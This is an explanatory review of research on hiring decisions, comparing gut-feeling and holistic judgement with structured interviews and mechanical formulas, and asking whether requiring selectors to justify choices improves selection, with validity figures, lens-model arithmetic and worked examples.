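# Gut feeling and structured judgement in hiring, and whether requiring reasons improves selection

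## What gut feeling, structured judgement and justification mean in hiring

Personnel selection is how an employer chooses among job applicants. Psychologists have studied it for about a hundred years, looking at both what to find out about applicants, through interviews, tests or application forms, and how to turn those findings into a decision. Many people who hire decide by overall impression, while researchers have mostly recommended fixed questions, separate ratings and a formula. A compromise is to let selectors use their own judgement but require them to justify it. Whether that leads to better hires depends a good deal on what "justify" and "better" mean.

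In *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) use the example of a company choosing between five invented candidates for a middle-management post. Each candidate has a cognitive ability test score, a conscientiousness score from a personality questionnaire, a biodata score (points for background and past experience) and an interview rating, all on a scale from 1 to 5. A selector also rates their overall impression of each candidate on the same scale.

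| Candidate | Ability test | Conscientiousness | Biodata | Interview | Sum of the four | Overall impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 13 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 13.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 2.5 |

A selector who goes by overall impression hires candidate 2 or candidate 3. A selector who adds up the four scores hires candidate 5, whom the first selector ranked next to last, and ranks candidate 3 last. The candidates are invented, so the table can't show who would have done the job best, but it does show how much two selectors can disagree when they have the same information.

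Each score in the table is a cue, meaning one piece of information about a candidate. The first selector practised holistic combination, which means weighing the cues in one's head to reach an overall judgement. If the impression came quickly and without stated steps, it was also a gut feeling, or intuition. Vincent, Guidice and Mero, in *Should you follow your gut?*, describe intuition as the product of automatic, unconscious processing, which is close to what managers mean by "gut instinct". Holistic combination is the wider term, because it also covers a selector who spends an afternoon on the files, argues the case with colleagues and writes a page of reasons. Meijer and colleagues say explicitly that giving an explanation does not make the combination less holistic, and Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*,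 count group consensus meetings as holistic too.

The second selector used mechanical combination, a formula or rule applied identically to every candidate. It doesn't require a computer, and the weights can differ. If the company counts the ability test and the interview double, candidate 5 still wins, with 25 points, but candidates 2 and 4 swap places. People still have to choose the cues and set the weights, and an interviewer's subjective rating can be one of the inputs.

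Structured judgement follows steps fixed in advance: set criteria, the same questions for everyone, separate ratings and a set way to combine them. In *Improving Workplace Judgments by Reducing Noise*, Highhouse and Brooks describe it as breaking the judgement into parts, agreeing on standards and applying them consistently.

### Collecting information and combining it

Collecting information about candidates and combining it are separate steps, and an employer can structure either one without the other. The term "structured" therefore applies to more than interviews.

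The main tool for collecting information about candidates is the structured interview, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers on a set scale. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees hiring for the federal government, describes structure as a matter of degree in *Structured Interviews*. At the low end, interviewers ask what they like and give the applicant an overall rating. At the high end, even the follow-up questions are fixed, and interviewers compare answers with written benchmarks.

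An employer can structure how it collects information about applicants, how it combines that information into a decision, both or neither. A manager who chats freely with each applicant and picks the one who felt right has structured neither step. One who chats freely, rates the chat out of five and adds the rating to a test score has structured only the second. One who runs a structured interview and then asks the panel who they liked, instead of adding up the scores, has structured only the first. To structure the whole decision, an employer has to fix the questions, the ratings and how the ratings are added up.

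A panel with score sheets is probably the most common form of "structured" hiring. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, reviewed research from 1997 to 2010 and coded 104 interviews for 15 components of structure. About 74% used the same questions for everyone and 66% used rating scales with described levels, but only 11% combined the ratings statistically. The typical interview had about six of the 15 components. The coding covers only interviews that researchers wrote about and depends on what each article reported, so the figures describe published research better than everyday hiring. Eichenauer (2024), in *The Gargantuan Gap*, says that in practice, too, hiring managers most often use judgement to combine a candidate's results from several selection procedures.

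A study that finds structured interviews better may therefore have tested only how information is collected. Kuncel and colleagues, summarizing earlier reviews, report that people gather information effectively but are less good at combining it.

### Validity in plain numbers

Researchers grade a selection method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' selection scores and their later job performance. Validity runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect prediction). Sackett and colleagues re-analysed the validation research and estimated a validity of .19 for unstructured interviews and .42 for structured ones. Two conversions make these numbers easier to interpret.

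The first conversion gives the chance that, of two candidates, the higher scorer is also the better performer. Assume scores and performance are normally distributed together with correlation r, and draw two applicants at random. The gap between their scores and the gap between their performances then also have correlation r. The higher scorer is the better performer whenever the two gaps point the same way. Both are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π and both are negative with the same probability, so the total is

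1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The higher-rated of two applicants turns out to be the better performer about 56% of the time at r = .19 and about 64% at r = .42, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, credits the formula to the psychologist William Dunlap and illustrates it with the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at .40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's. A structured interview therefore predicts which of two applicants will do better work about as well as two fathers' heights predict which son will be taller. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, recommend this kind of translation because a correlation is an average of products of standardised scores, which doesn't correspond to anything people can see.

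Popular accounts also use this method. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write in *Noise* (quoted by Boise State Public Radio, 2021) that the candidate who did better in the interview has a 56% to 61% chance of being the better one. Applying the formula in reverse gives validities of roughly .19 to .34.

The second conversion gives the average gain across a group of hires. On average, an applicant whose score lies z standard deviations above the mean will perform r × z standard deviations above the mean. The average gain from selection is therefore r times the average standardised score of the people hired. If an employer hires the top tenth of applicants, that average score is about 1.75, so the gain is .33 standard deviations of performance at r = .19 and .74 at r = .42. The average hire then performs at about the 63rd percentile of the applicant pool at the lower r and the 77th at the higher.

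That looks much better than 64% compared with a coin toss's 50%, but both figures describe the same interview, and the difference comes from selectivity. An employer who can turn away nine applicants in ten gains a lot from a modest correlation. One who has to hire nine in ten gains almost nothing, because those hired score on average only about .20 standard deviations above the applicant mean, which reduces the gain at r = .42 to .08.

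The gains also assume that the employer would otherwise hire at random, which hardly anyone does. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, a review of a US government testing programme, corrects for this by subtracting the validity of whatever the employer does already. Moving from unstructured to structured interviews is then worth (.42 − .19) × 1.75, or about .40 standard deviations, when hiring the top tenth. *Continuous and monetary utility*, a guide to statistical software for such calculations, gives an example with 100 hires who stay three years, a test with validity .35 and a standard deviation of performance worth $50,000 a year. The test is worth about $7.3 million compared with random hiring, but only about $3.1 million compared with an existing procedure with validity .20. All these estimates also assume that the top scorers accept the job, which they may not.

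A validity of .42 accounts for about 18% of the variation in performance. Highhouse, in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, argues that much of what determines someone's performance cannot be known on the day of hiring, and that managers resist formulas partly because formulas make the resulting prediction error visible.

### Four things that pass for "requiring justification"

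Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain or answer for a judgement to someone else. When employers, lawmakers and researchers talk about making selectors justify their decisions, they can mean at least four different demands. In the example, the selector wants candidate 2 but can see that candidate 5 has the higher total.

Her employer might have asked her to state her criteria before she saw any candidates. Meijer and colleagues begin their procedure this way, by deciding what to predict and then choosing the cues. A more limited version appears on the question-and-answer page of OPM's *Structured Interviews*, which recommends weighting competencies equally and documenting the reasons for any other weights. To rank candidate 2 first by weighting the interview more heavily, our selector would have to declare that the interview counts more than five times as much as each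 of the other cues. Few people would commit to that weighting in advance, though many might apply it afterwards without noticing.

She might instead know that she will have to justify how she reached the decision. This is process accountability, which some papers call procedural accountability. She can satisfy it by adding up scores. She can also satisfy it by sincerely describing how carefully she weighed everything in her head, unless whoever hears the account knows how this differs from adding up scores and cares about the difference.

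Under outcome accountability, the company judges her by how candidate 2 turns out and doesn't ask about her method. By the arithmetic above, a selector who always follows a score with validity .42 will still pick the worse of two candidates about 36 times in 100, so one bad hire is very weak evidence about how well she chose.

The last demand is for written reasons after the choice. If it takes her by surprise, it comes too late to shape her thinking, although she might reread the file and change her mind. If she knows the form is coming, it works more like process accountability. Some employers want reasons only for an override, a human decision that departs from the recommendation of a test, formula or AI system. An AI recommendation is a score, ranking or hire/reject suggestion that software gives to a human who makes the decision. In the example, she would write a note if she hired candidate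 2 and nothing if she hired candidate 5. In some places the law adds its own duty to give reasons. Requiring reasons only for overrides makes it more work to disagree with the recommendation than to agree. This should improve hiring where the recommendation is better than the selector's exceptions, and do harm where it isn't.

The evidence differs from one demand for reasons to the next, and a result for one can't be assumed to apply to another. Stating criteria early is part of structure, so the validation studies are relevant to it, but they seldom separate its effect from those of the other components. Research on accountability has mostly compared holding people accountable for their process with holding them accountable for outcomes, often using tasks unrelated to hiring. Direct evidence is scarcest on whether writing reasons afterwards, or only for overrides, leads to hiring people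 who do better work.

### What counts as better selection

Later job performance is the obvious measure of whether selection worked, and it usually means a supervisor's rating. Kuncel and colleagues also include advancement and performance in training. Ratings are unreliable, which lowers their correlations with selection measures. In their illustration, a validity of .25 becomes .32 after correction for a performance measure with a reliability of .60. Anyone comparing two studies has to check whether both made this correction.

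Tenure, or how long people stay, is a separate outcome. Meijer and colleagues note that task performance and turnover may be only weakly related, so predicting each could require different cues and weights. A company that designs its selection rule to find people who will stay may hire workers who stay longer but perform no better.

Many experiments are too short to measure either outcome, so they measure agreement with experts instead. Vincent and colleagues had recruiters and students listen to ten pairs of recorded answers to interview questions and choose the better answer in each pair. The researchers wrote one answer in each pair to be better, and experienced recruiters confirmed the ranking. A participant's score was the number of choices that matched this ranking. The score shows how well people recognise answers that experts like, but because nobody was hired, it can't show whether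 those who give such answers do good work.

Agreement among interviewers is different from accuracy, since two interviewers who both favour confident talkers will agree and may both be wrong. But low agreement limits how well interviews can predict performance. Highhouse cites an estimate that traditional interviews are so inconsistent from one interviewer to the next that they could never explain more than 10% of the variation in performance. Requiring interviewers to explain their ratings could plausibly make them more consistent without making them more accurate, if they all learn to give the same respectable reasons.

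Group bias includes treating equally qualified people differently because of sex, race or age. It also includes what OPM calls adverse impact, where a procedure screens out one group at a higher rate than another. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* reports the validity of each common method alongside the average gap in scores between White and Black applicants, because an employer who picks methods by validity alone overlooks that gap. Meijer and colleagues note that a rule can include diversity as an aim, which may change who ranks first.

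A study's setting affects what it can measure. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can give every participant the same candidates and check for bias by changing only a name. An employer's records contain real performance, but only for the people it hired, so they don't show how the rejected applicants would have done.

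## Why judgement goes wrong and when intuition can be trusted

The argument for adding up the scores and hiring candidate 5 goes back to Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. Meehl wrote mostly about clinicians, who forecast outcomes such as whether a patient will recover. But hiring managers face the same choice between combining information holistically and combining it mechanically.

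### Meehl's case for the formula

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, restated the argument four decades later and answered its critics. Meehl's argument is about how someone weighs an interview against the other evidence afterwards. He did not object to interviews themselves, since a formula can include an interviewer's rating.

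Grove and Meehl argue that when people combine cues, they don't give them the best weights or stick to the weights they have. Meehl answered the objection that human beings are too complex for a formula by comparing the task to a supermarket checkout, where the clerk adds up the prices instead of guessing the total by looking at the heap. A more complicated pricing rule would be no reason to start guessing.

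Extra information doesn't necessarily make judgement more accurate. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' forecasts of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test and high-school grades. The counsellors had both of those, plus personality scores, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their forecasts were about as good as the equation's for women and worse for men. By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 such comparisons, and the clinicians were more accurate in none of them. By 1996 they had been clearly more accurate in eight out of 136. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and use a simple formula.

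Selectors often say they use both methods, but they still have to choose when the two disagree. Grove and Meehl give the example of a dental school applicant called Jones. If the equation predicts that he will do well and the dean's committee predicts that he will do poorly, the school can't both admit and reject him. *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of using both methods in sequence. In clinical synthesis, the selector sees the formula's prediction and then decides for herself, which is still holistic combination. In mechanical synthesis, she gives her own overall rating and the formula includes it as another cue with a fixed weight. A recruiter who reads an AI recommendation and then decides is doing clinical synthesis.

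Another common reply is that statistics describe groups, while each applicant is unique. Grove and Meehl ask how a patient would feel about a doctor who refused, for that reason, to give an operation's success rate. They also imagine a prisoner who has to play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one live round and a revolver with five. The odds matter to him even though he will play only once, and they matter in much the same way to a manager who fills one post this year.

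They concede that every person belongs to many groups with different success rates. An applicant may be a graduate, a career changer and an employee's friend, and the statistics don't show which group's record to use.

Grove and Meehl argue that predicting behaviour by understanding an individual requires a fairly complete theory of behaviour, access to the variables in the theory and accurate ways to measure them. They think no social science has any of these, and an hour's interview doesn't supply them. Their argument applies to selectors who would say that they are working out why a candidate behaves as they do, not estimating odds.

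### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best counterexample. A sociologist's equation gives Professor X a probability of .84 of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his femur a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody sensible would still use .84. Psychologists now use "broken leg" for any rare, decisive fact that a formula leaves out. There are many different facts of this kind, so together they could matter in a good number of cases.

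Some facts about an applicant justify overriding a formula's prediction, just as a broken leg justifies overriding a prediction that someone will go to the cinema. An applicant may have lost the licence that the job requires, or may mention that she is emigrating in the spring. But Grove and Meehl point out that the broken leg is an unusual case, because anybody can check that the hip cast is there and everybody agrees on how it affects cinema-going. An interviewer's impression that an applicant "was evasive about his last job" is harder to check, and people may disagree about what it predicts.

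They also point out that when a selector and a formula make the same yes-or-no prediction, both are right or both are wrong. So the selector can beat the formula overall only by being right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. Since clinicians seldom beat formulas, their overrides can't usually be right more often than wrong.

Broken legs can still be useful despite this, because selectors also depart from formulas for other reasons. Suppose a recruiter and a formula each give verdicts on 100 applicants and disagree about 20. Four of the disagreements are real broken legs, and she is right about all four. The other 16 arise because she weighs the same information differently from one file to the next, and she is right about five of those. She is therefore right about nine of the 20 and the formula about 11, so following the formula throughout would be slightly better than following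 her.

She would do better still, getting 15 out of 20 right, if she followed the formula except for the four broken legs. The worst policy would be to talk her out of unusual exceptions while she kept weighing everything else in her head, which would leave her with five right. Grove and Meehl saw this danger and suggested teaching clinicians to set a high threshold and override only for clear-cut broken legs, though they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

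A company that wants written reasons for overrides could use them to enforce such a threshold. Somebody would have to read them, accepting reasons like "her licence has expired" and rejecting ones like "not quite the right fit". If the company accepted any reason, all 20 overrides would go through.

### The lens model

Researchers can use the lens model, which began with the psychologist Egon Brunswik, to measure how much accuracy a judge loses by weighting cues poorly and how much by weighting them inconsistently. The Brunswik Society (2025) describes the model as symmetrical, with the environment on one side and the judge on the other. The cues lie between them, like a lens.

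Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the mathematics. Take a pile of past applicants with their cues, the recruiter's ratings and their later performance. Find the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts performance, and then the weighted sum that best reproduces the recruiter's ratings. Neither sum fits perfectly, so each leaves a remainder. The lens model equation is

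Accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²) × (1 − Rs²)).

Every term is a correlation. Karelaia and Hogarth averaged them over 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgements.

| Term | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well the judge's ratings match the real outcome; in hiring, the validity of the ratings | .55 |
| G | Match: how closely predictions from the judge's weights agree with predictions from the best weights | .81 |
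| Re | Predictability: how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome | .79 |
| Rs | Consistency: how well the judge's own weights reproduce the judge's actual ratings | .80 |
| C | Unmodelled knowledge: how far the remainders agree, meaning the part of the outcome and the part of the ratings that the weighted sums miss | .05 |

If the judge has no valid knowledge beyond the weighted cues, C is zero and accuracy is G × Re × Rs. None of the three can exceed 1, so accuracy can't be higher than the lowest of them. Even a perfectly consistent recruiter with perfect weights can't be more accurate than Re, which depends on the job and the cues.

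Suppose a recruiter's weights are close to the best ones (G = .9) and she applies them fairly consistently (Rs = .75). In this job, the best weighting of the cues correlates .5 with performance, well below the average for lens model studies. Her accuracy is .9 × .5 × .75, or about .34. A formula that applied her weights with perfect consistency would raise Rs to 1 and accuracy to .9 × .5, or .45. The whole gain comes from consistency, because the formula uses the same weights she does.

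In 1970, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians read personality test profiles and say whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. He built a formula from each clinician's answers and found that the formulas did better than the clinicians they copied. Grove and Meehl report that the effect is small but has held up in 15 studies. They also cite Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan's finding that randomly chosen weights do as well as copied ones, which suggests that applying weights consistently matters more than choosing them precisely. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the formulas average .64 and the judges .55, though Karelaia and Hogarth note that a proper test needs new cases.

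In the equation, C captures the effect of broken legs. Across the studies that used experts as judges, C averaged .17, against .03 for novices, so experts do seem to pick up something that the weighted sums miss, perhaps extra information or a subtler use of the same cues. A C of .17 raises the invented recruiter's accuracy from .34 to .43, just below the formula's .45, and she would overtake the formula once C passed about .20. However, experts showed no overall advantage in accuracy in these studies. Experts' weights matched the environment less well than novices' weights did (G of .68 against .83), although this difference disappeared once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for the harder tasks that experts faced.

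### What giving reasons could do to accuracy

The equation also shows how a duty to justify could help or hurt. A recruiter who expects to explain herself may go through the same points for every candidate, which would raise Rs. She may also favour whatever is easiest to put into words, such as "eight years' experience", over the way an applicant reasoned through a problem, even if the reasoning is the better predictor, which would lower G. The table sets C to zero, and its last column converts validity to the chance that the higher-rated of two applicants is the better performer.

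| Invented case (Re = .5) | G | Rs | Accuracy | Higher-rated applicant is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter gives no reasons | .9 | .75 | .34 | 61% |
| Reasons make her more consistent | .9 | .9 | .41 | 63% |
| More consistent, but she favours what is easy to explain | .7 | .9 | .32 | 60% |
| Formula with her original weights | .9 | 1 | .45 | 65% |

Re is the same in every row, so the comparison depends only on G × Rs. Once her consistency (Rs) reaches .9, justification improves her accuracy as long as G stays above .75. It can therefore still help if her weights are somewhat distorted, but not if they are heavily distorted.

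Requiring reasons can lower accuracy if it removes unmodelled knowledge (C). Suppose the recruiter starts with C at .17 and accuracy at .43. If having to give reasons raises her consistency to .9 but makes her drop every hunch she can't defend on paper, C falls to zero and accuracy slips to .41, even though her weights are as good as before. If her hunches were worthless, dropping them would not lower her accuracy.

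All these numbers are invented, and the equation can't predict what people do when asked for reasons, but it helps in interpreting the experiments. The consistency of ratings is close to Rs, so justification could make ratings more consistent while making them less accurate. To find out whether selection improved, a researcher needs an outcome to compare the ratings with.

### When experience produces good intuition

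Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, started from cases where intuition succeeds. In the 1980s he and his colleagues looked at how fire commanders decide what to do when they have no time to compare options. The commanders usually came up with a single option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying it out in that building and, if it seemed likely to work, acted on it. If they saw a flaw, they changed the plan, and if they couldn't fix it, they moved on to the next most plausible one. They could do this because they had seen or imagined a great many fires in more than ten years on the job.

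Klein's colleagues found something similar among nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't describe how they knew. The researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and drew out a set of cues. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

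If the hospital had accepted nurses' suspicions only with a written explanation, it would have rejected some accurate warnings. But careful questioning brought out the cues behind their suspicions, and other nurses could then learn them. So how an organisation asks for reasons may matter as much as whether it asks.

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition. He and Gary Klein expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* in 2009, but they mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation calls up something in memory, which supplies the answer. A nurse recognises that a baby is ill in the same way that anyone recognises that a friend is tired.

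On this account, an intuition can be skilled only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fires and sick infants give early signs, but share prices mostly don't, because any public information that predicted a price would already have moved it. People still have intuitions when these conditions are missing, and those intuitions feel no different from skilled ones. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

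The management researchers Erik Dane and Michael Pratt defend intuition more strongly, arguing that it can match or beat analysis in complex tasks that are hard to break into steps. With Kevin Rockmann, they ran experiments comparing intuition with analysis on tasks that included rating the difficulty of basketball shots and telling real designer handbags from fakes. Boston College reports that people could rely on intuition for a broad evaluation, and that it worked better the more they knew about the subject.

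The result looks encouraging for hiring because choosing a colleague is also a broad evaluation. But hiring means predicting an applicant's performance, which depends partly on a manager and team the applicant hasn't met, whereas a handbag is already real or fake when somebody looks at it.

Karelaia and Hogarth's data partly support this defence. Judges matched the right weights less well when a task had more than three cues (G of .71 against .88), so complexity alone doesn't favour unaided judgement. But within those larger tasks, judges who had to find or assess the cues for themselves, as interviewers do, reached an accuracy of .62, against .46 for those who received the cues ready-made. This may mean that people are better at noticing and rating things than at combining them, which is roughly the distinction Meehl drew.

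### Hiring against the two conditions

Hiring only partly meets the condition of regularity. Structured interviews and tests predict performance, so valid cues exist, but a validity of .42 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Cues that predict success in sales may also not do so in accounts. Kahneman and Klein class poker as a regular environment even though luck decides many hands, and a recruiter could fairly compare hiring to it, but poker players, unlike recruiters, see thousands of hands and learn the result of most of them within minutes.

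Where cues are weak, Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to do better than people, because statistical analysis is better at finding faint regularities and a formula applies them every time.

Feedback is the larger problem. A recruiter may wait a year to hear how a hire is doing, if she hears at all, and then gets only a supervisor's opinion. She never learns how the people she rejected would have done. If 70 of 100 applicants would do the job well, and she hires 20 by a method no better than chance, about 14 of her hires will do well. She sees 14 successes and 6 failures and can easily believe that she is a good judge of people. But 56 of the 80 people she rejected would also have done well, the same 70% rate as among her hires.

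Some feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow Robin Hogarth's idea of a "wicked" environment, in which experience teaches the wrong lesson. His example is an early 20th-century doctor who had a feeling for which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Hiring could work like this in a milder way, since a manager who champions a candidate may give her the best projects and later write her performance review.

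Even prompt feedback may not be enough. Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback on 861 cases, and they still fell well short of an equation with four equally weighted variables. Karelaia and Hogarth compared learning studies and found no evidence that people improved when told how their judgements turned out. People did improve when researchers told them how the cues related to the outcome. An employer could do the same by telling recruiters which interview questions have predicted performance. The learning studies averaged about a hundred practice trials, so they can't rule out slower learning over a career.

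The record of experienced selectors fits this diagnosis. James Shanteau's 1992 review listed personnel selectors, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among the professions whose experienced members perform poorly, and livestock judges and chess masters among those whose experienced members do well. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman used field tests and interviews to assess candidates for officer training. He felt sure that he could tell who would do well, but statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity. Even after seeing the statistics, he still felt sure about each new candidate, which he named the illusion of validity.

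Members of a hiring panel may still have some skill. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are expert in some of their tasks and not in others. A senior programmer who has spent years reading code and seeing which code breaks may have a trustworthy intuition about an applicant's work sample. She has had no comparable practice in forecasting whether the applicant will be a good colleague in three years. An employer can use her intuition about code by asking her to rate the sample and counting the rating as a cue in a formula.

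Formulas also need certain conditions, as Klein's side stresses. Kahneman and Klein agree that building one takes confidence in the list of cues, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases and reason to think that conditions won't soon change. A firm that hires a finance director every eight years has no body of similar cases. Grove and Meehl answer that equal weights work well in new settings, and that a rule made from the pooled opinions of local experts will almost certainly do as well as those experts separately. That is a fair answer when the firm knows roughly which cues matter. If it doesn't, the rule will consistently apply the wrong cues, and in the equation's terms a low G will cancel the gain in Rs.

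Selectors can't tell whether to trust an intuition by how confident they feel. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence depends largely on whether the evidence is consistent, and weak evidence can be very consistent when it is redundant. An interviewer who likes an applicant's manner, and then infers enthusiasm and leadership from the same half hour, has formed one impression that feels like three separate ones. Writing a justification may make the interviewer's account more coherent and the interviewer more certain without adding any evidence about the applicant.

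## Studies that compare selection scores with later job performance

A validation study compares people's selection scores with their later job performance. But employers have no performance data on the people they rejected, and usually have only a supervisor's opinion of the people they hired. Validity estimates such as .42 for structured interviews and .19 for unstructured ones depend on how researchers allow for these two problems, and researchers still disagree about how to do that.

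Researchers run these studies in two ways. In a predictive study, they score applicants, wait while the employer hires some of them, and later compare the scores with the hires' performance. In a concurrent study, they interview or test current employees and compare the results with their current performance ratings. Concurrent studies are quicker and far more common. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists seven collections of validation studies in which 74% to 98% of the studies were concurrent.

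### Two distortions and their corrections

Suppose an employer interviews eight applicants, scores them from 1 to 8 and hires the top four. Suppose also that somebody could see how well all eight would have done the job.

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Performance | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
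| Hired | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Across all eight applicants, interview scores correlate .74 with performance. The employer sees only the four it hired, E to H, at work, and among them the correlation is .48. The interview is the same, but these four all scored fairly high, so their scores differ less and F's poor performance affects the correlation more. Psychologists call this range restriction.

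To undo it, a researcher needs to know how much more widely the scores varied among applicants than among hires. Here the standard deviations are 2.29 and 1.12, a ratio (U) of 2.05. The corrected correlation is

U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²),

which comes to about .74, the figure for the whole pool. Real samples seldom work out so neatly. Researchers also often don't know U, because nobody kept the rejected applicants' scores, and in a concurrent study there may never have been any.

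The other distortion comes from the ratings. Two supervisors' ratings of the same workers typically correlate only about .5 to .6, so much of each rating reflects the supervisor rather than the worker. Researchers correct for this by dividing the validity by the square root of the ratings' reliability. This raises the estimate by 29% if the reliability is .60 and by 39% if it is .52.

Sackett and colleagues show how the two corrections change the best-known interview figures. For structured interviews, the average raw correlation was .28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to .37, and correcting for range restriction raised it to .51. For unstructured interviews, the same corrections raised it from .21 to .27 and then to .38. Researchers on both sides of the dispute accept the aim of these corrections, since an employer wants to know how well an interview predicts applicants' real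 performance, not one boss's opinion of the people already hired. But nearly half of the .51 comes from the corrections, so a wrong value of U, the measure of range restriction, matters a great deal.

### The estimates of 1994 and 1998

*The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) combined 245 correlations from 86,311 people. After correction for range restriction and for measurement error in the performance ratings, structured interviews had an average validity of .44 for job performance and unstructured ones .33. In the early 1990s many personnel psychologists, including McDaniel and colleagues by their own account, thought that interviews predicted little.

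Validity varied between settings by more than chance and the known distortions would explain, with a standard deviation of .27 for structured interviews and .12 for unstructured ones. McDaniel and colleagues estimated that nine in ten structured interviews would have a validity above .09, and nine in ten unstructured interviews would have one above .17. An employer who cared most about avoiding a useless interview could have read these figures as a reason to leave interviews unstructured.

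Structure also made little difference to how well interviews predicted performance in training. The average correlation was .34 for structured interviews and .36 for unstructured ones, although a single study supplied 37,862 of the 47,576 people in the unstructured average.

Interviewers who had seen applicants' ability test scores predicted job performance less well than interviewers who hadn't (.26 against .45). They may have combined the scores badly with their own impressions, or their employers may already have screened out the low scorers, leaving less variation to predict. Most of the studies didn't record whether interviewers had seen test scores, and McDaniel and colleagues call the finding tentative.

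They also warn that the unstructured interviews in their collection were probably better than the usual kind. Every interviewer had to give a rating so that it could be correlated with performance, but many managers who chat with an applicant never write one down.

Frank Schmidt, one of the four researchers, then used these data in a summary with John Hunter that became the standard reference. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) compared 19 selection methods and estimated a validity of .51 for both structured interviews and cognitive ability tests, and .38 for unstructured interviews. Their interview figures are higher than the 1994 averages because they used only studies in which supervisors had rated performance for research purposes, as they thought ratings for pay and promotion were more biased. That choice was reasonable, but it left 36 studies of structured interviews and nine of unstructured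 ones, and those nine covered only 531 people.

### Why the estimates fell

Sackett and colleagues published their revision online in 2021 and in print in 2022. They object to how researchers chose U, and they admit that they used the same methods and taught them to their students.

If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the interview alone, the spread of interview scores among hires shrinks to .60 of its original size, so U (the original spread divided by the spread among hires) is 1.67. In a concurrent study, workers take the interview after the employer has already hired them on some other basis. Sackett and colleagues found that different selection methods correlate with one another at .50 at most. If the employer's old method correlates .50 with the new interview, hiring the top half on the old method shrinks the spread of interview scores only to .92, so U is 1.09 and the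 correction hardly matters.

McDaniel and colleagues had U values from only 14 studies, averaging 1.47, and applied them to all their studies. A study can normally supply U only if it tested applicants, so this probably greatly overstated how much range the many concurrent studies had lost. Sackett and colleagues dropped the range correction for these data, which left structured interviews at .37 and unstructured ones at .27. They made a similar adjustment to a newer collection by Allen Huffcutt and colleagues, who had assumed that employers in their concurrent studies hired only one applicant in 20, and got .45 and .18. Averaging the two collections by sample size produced .42 and .19.

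| Method | Schmidt and Hunter 1998 | Sackett and colleagues | Standard deviation across settings | Value that 90% of settings should exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .19 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .13 | .23 |
| Biodata, scored by what has predicted performance | .35 | .38 | .09 | .26 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .09 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .14 | .13 |
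| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | .16 | −.01 |

Structured interviews have the highest average validity. Their validity also varies more than that of any other method in the table, and an employer who wanted to limit the risk of a poor result would do better with biodata, which has the highest value in the last column. Roughly one structured interview in ten should have a validity above .66. For unstructured interviews the equivalent figure is about .40, which is close to the average for structured ones. If validities are normally distributed around these averages, an unstructured interview in one randomly chosen setting will predict performance better than a structured interview in another about 18% of the time.

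Nobody has fully explained the variation. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, a summary from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, points to the wide range of qualities that structured interviews try to measure. One company may use the format to assess technical judgement, while another uses it to assess friendliness.

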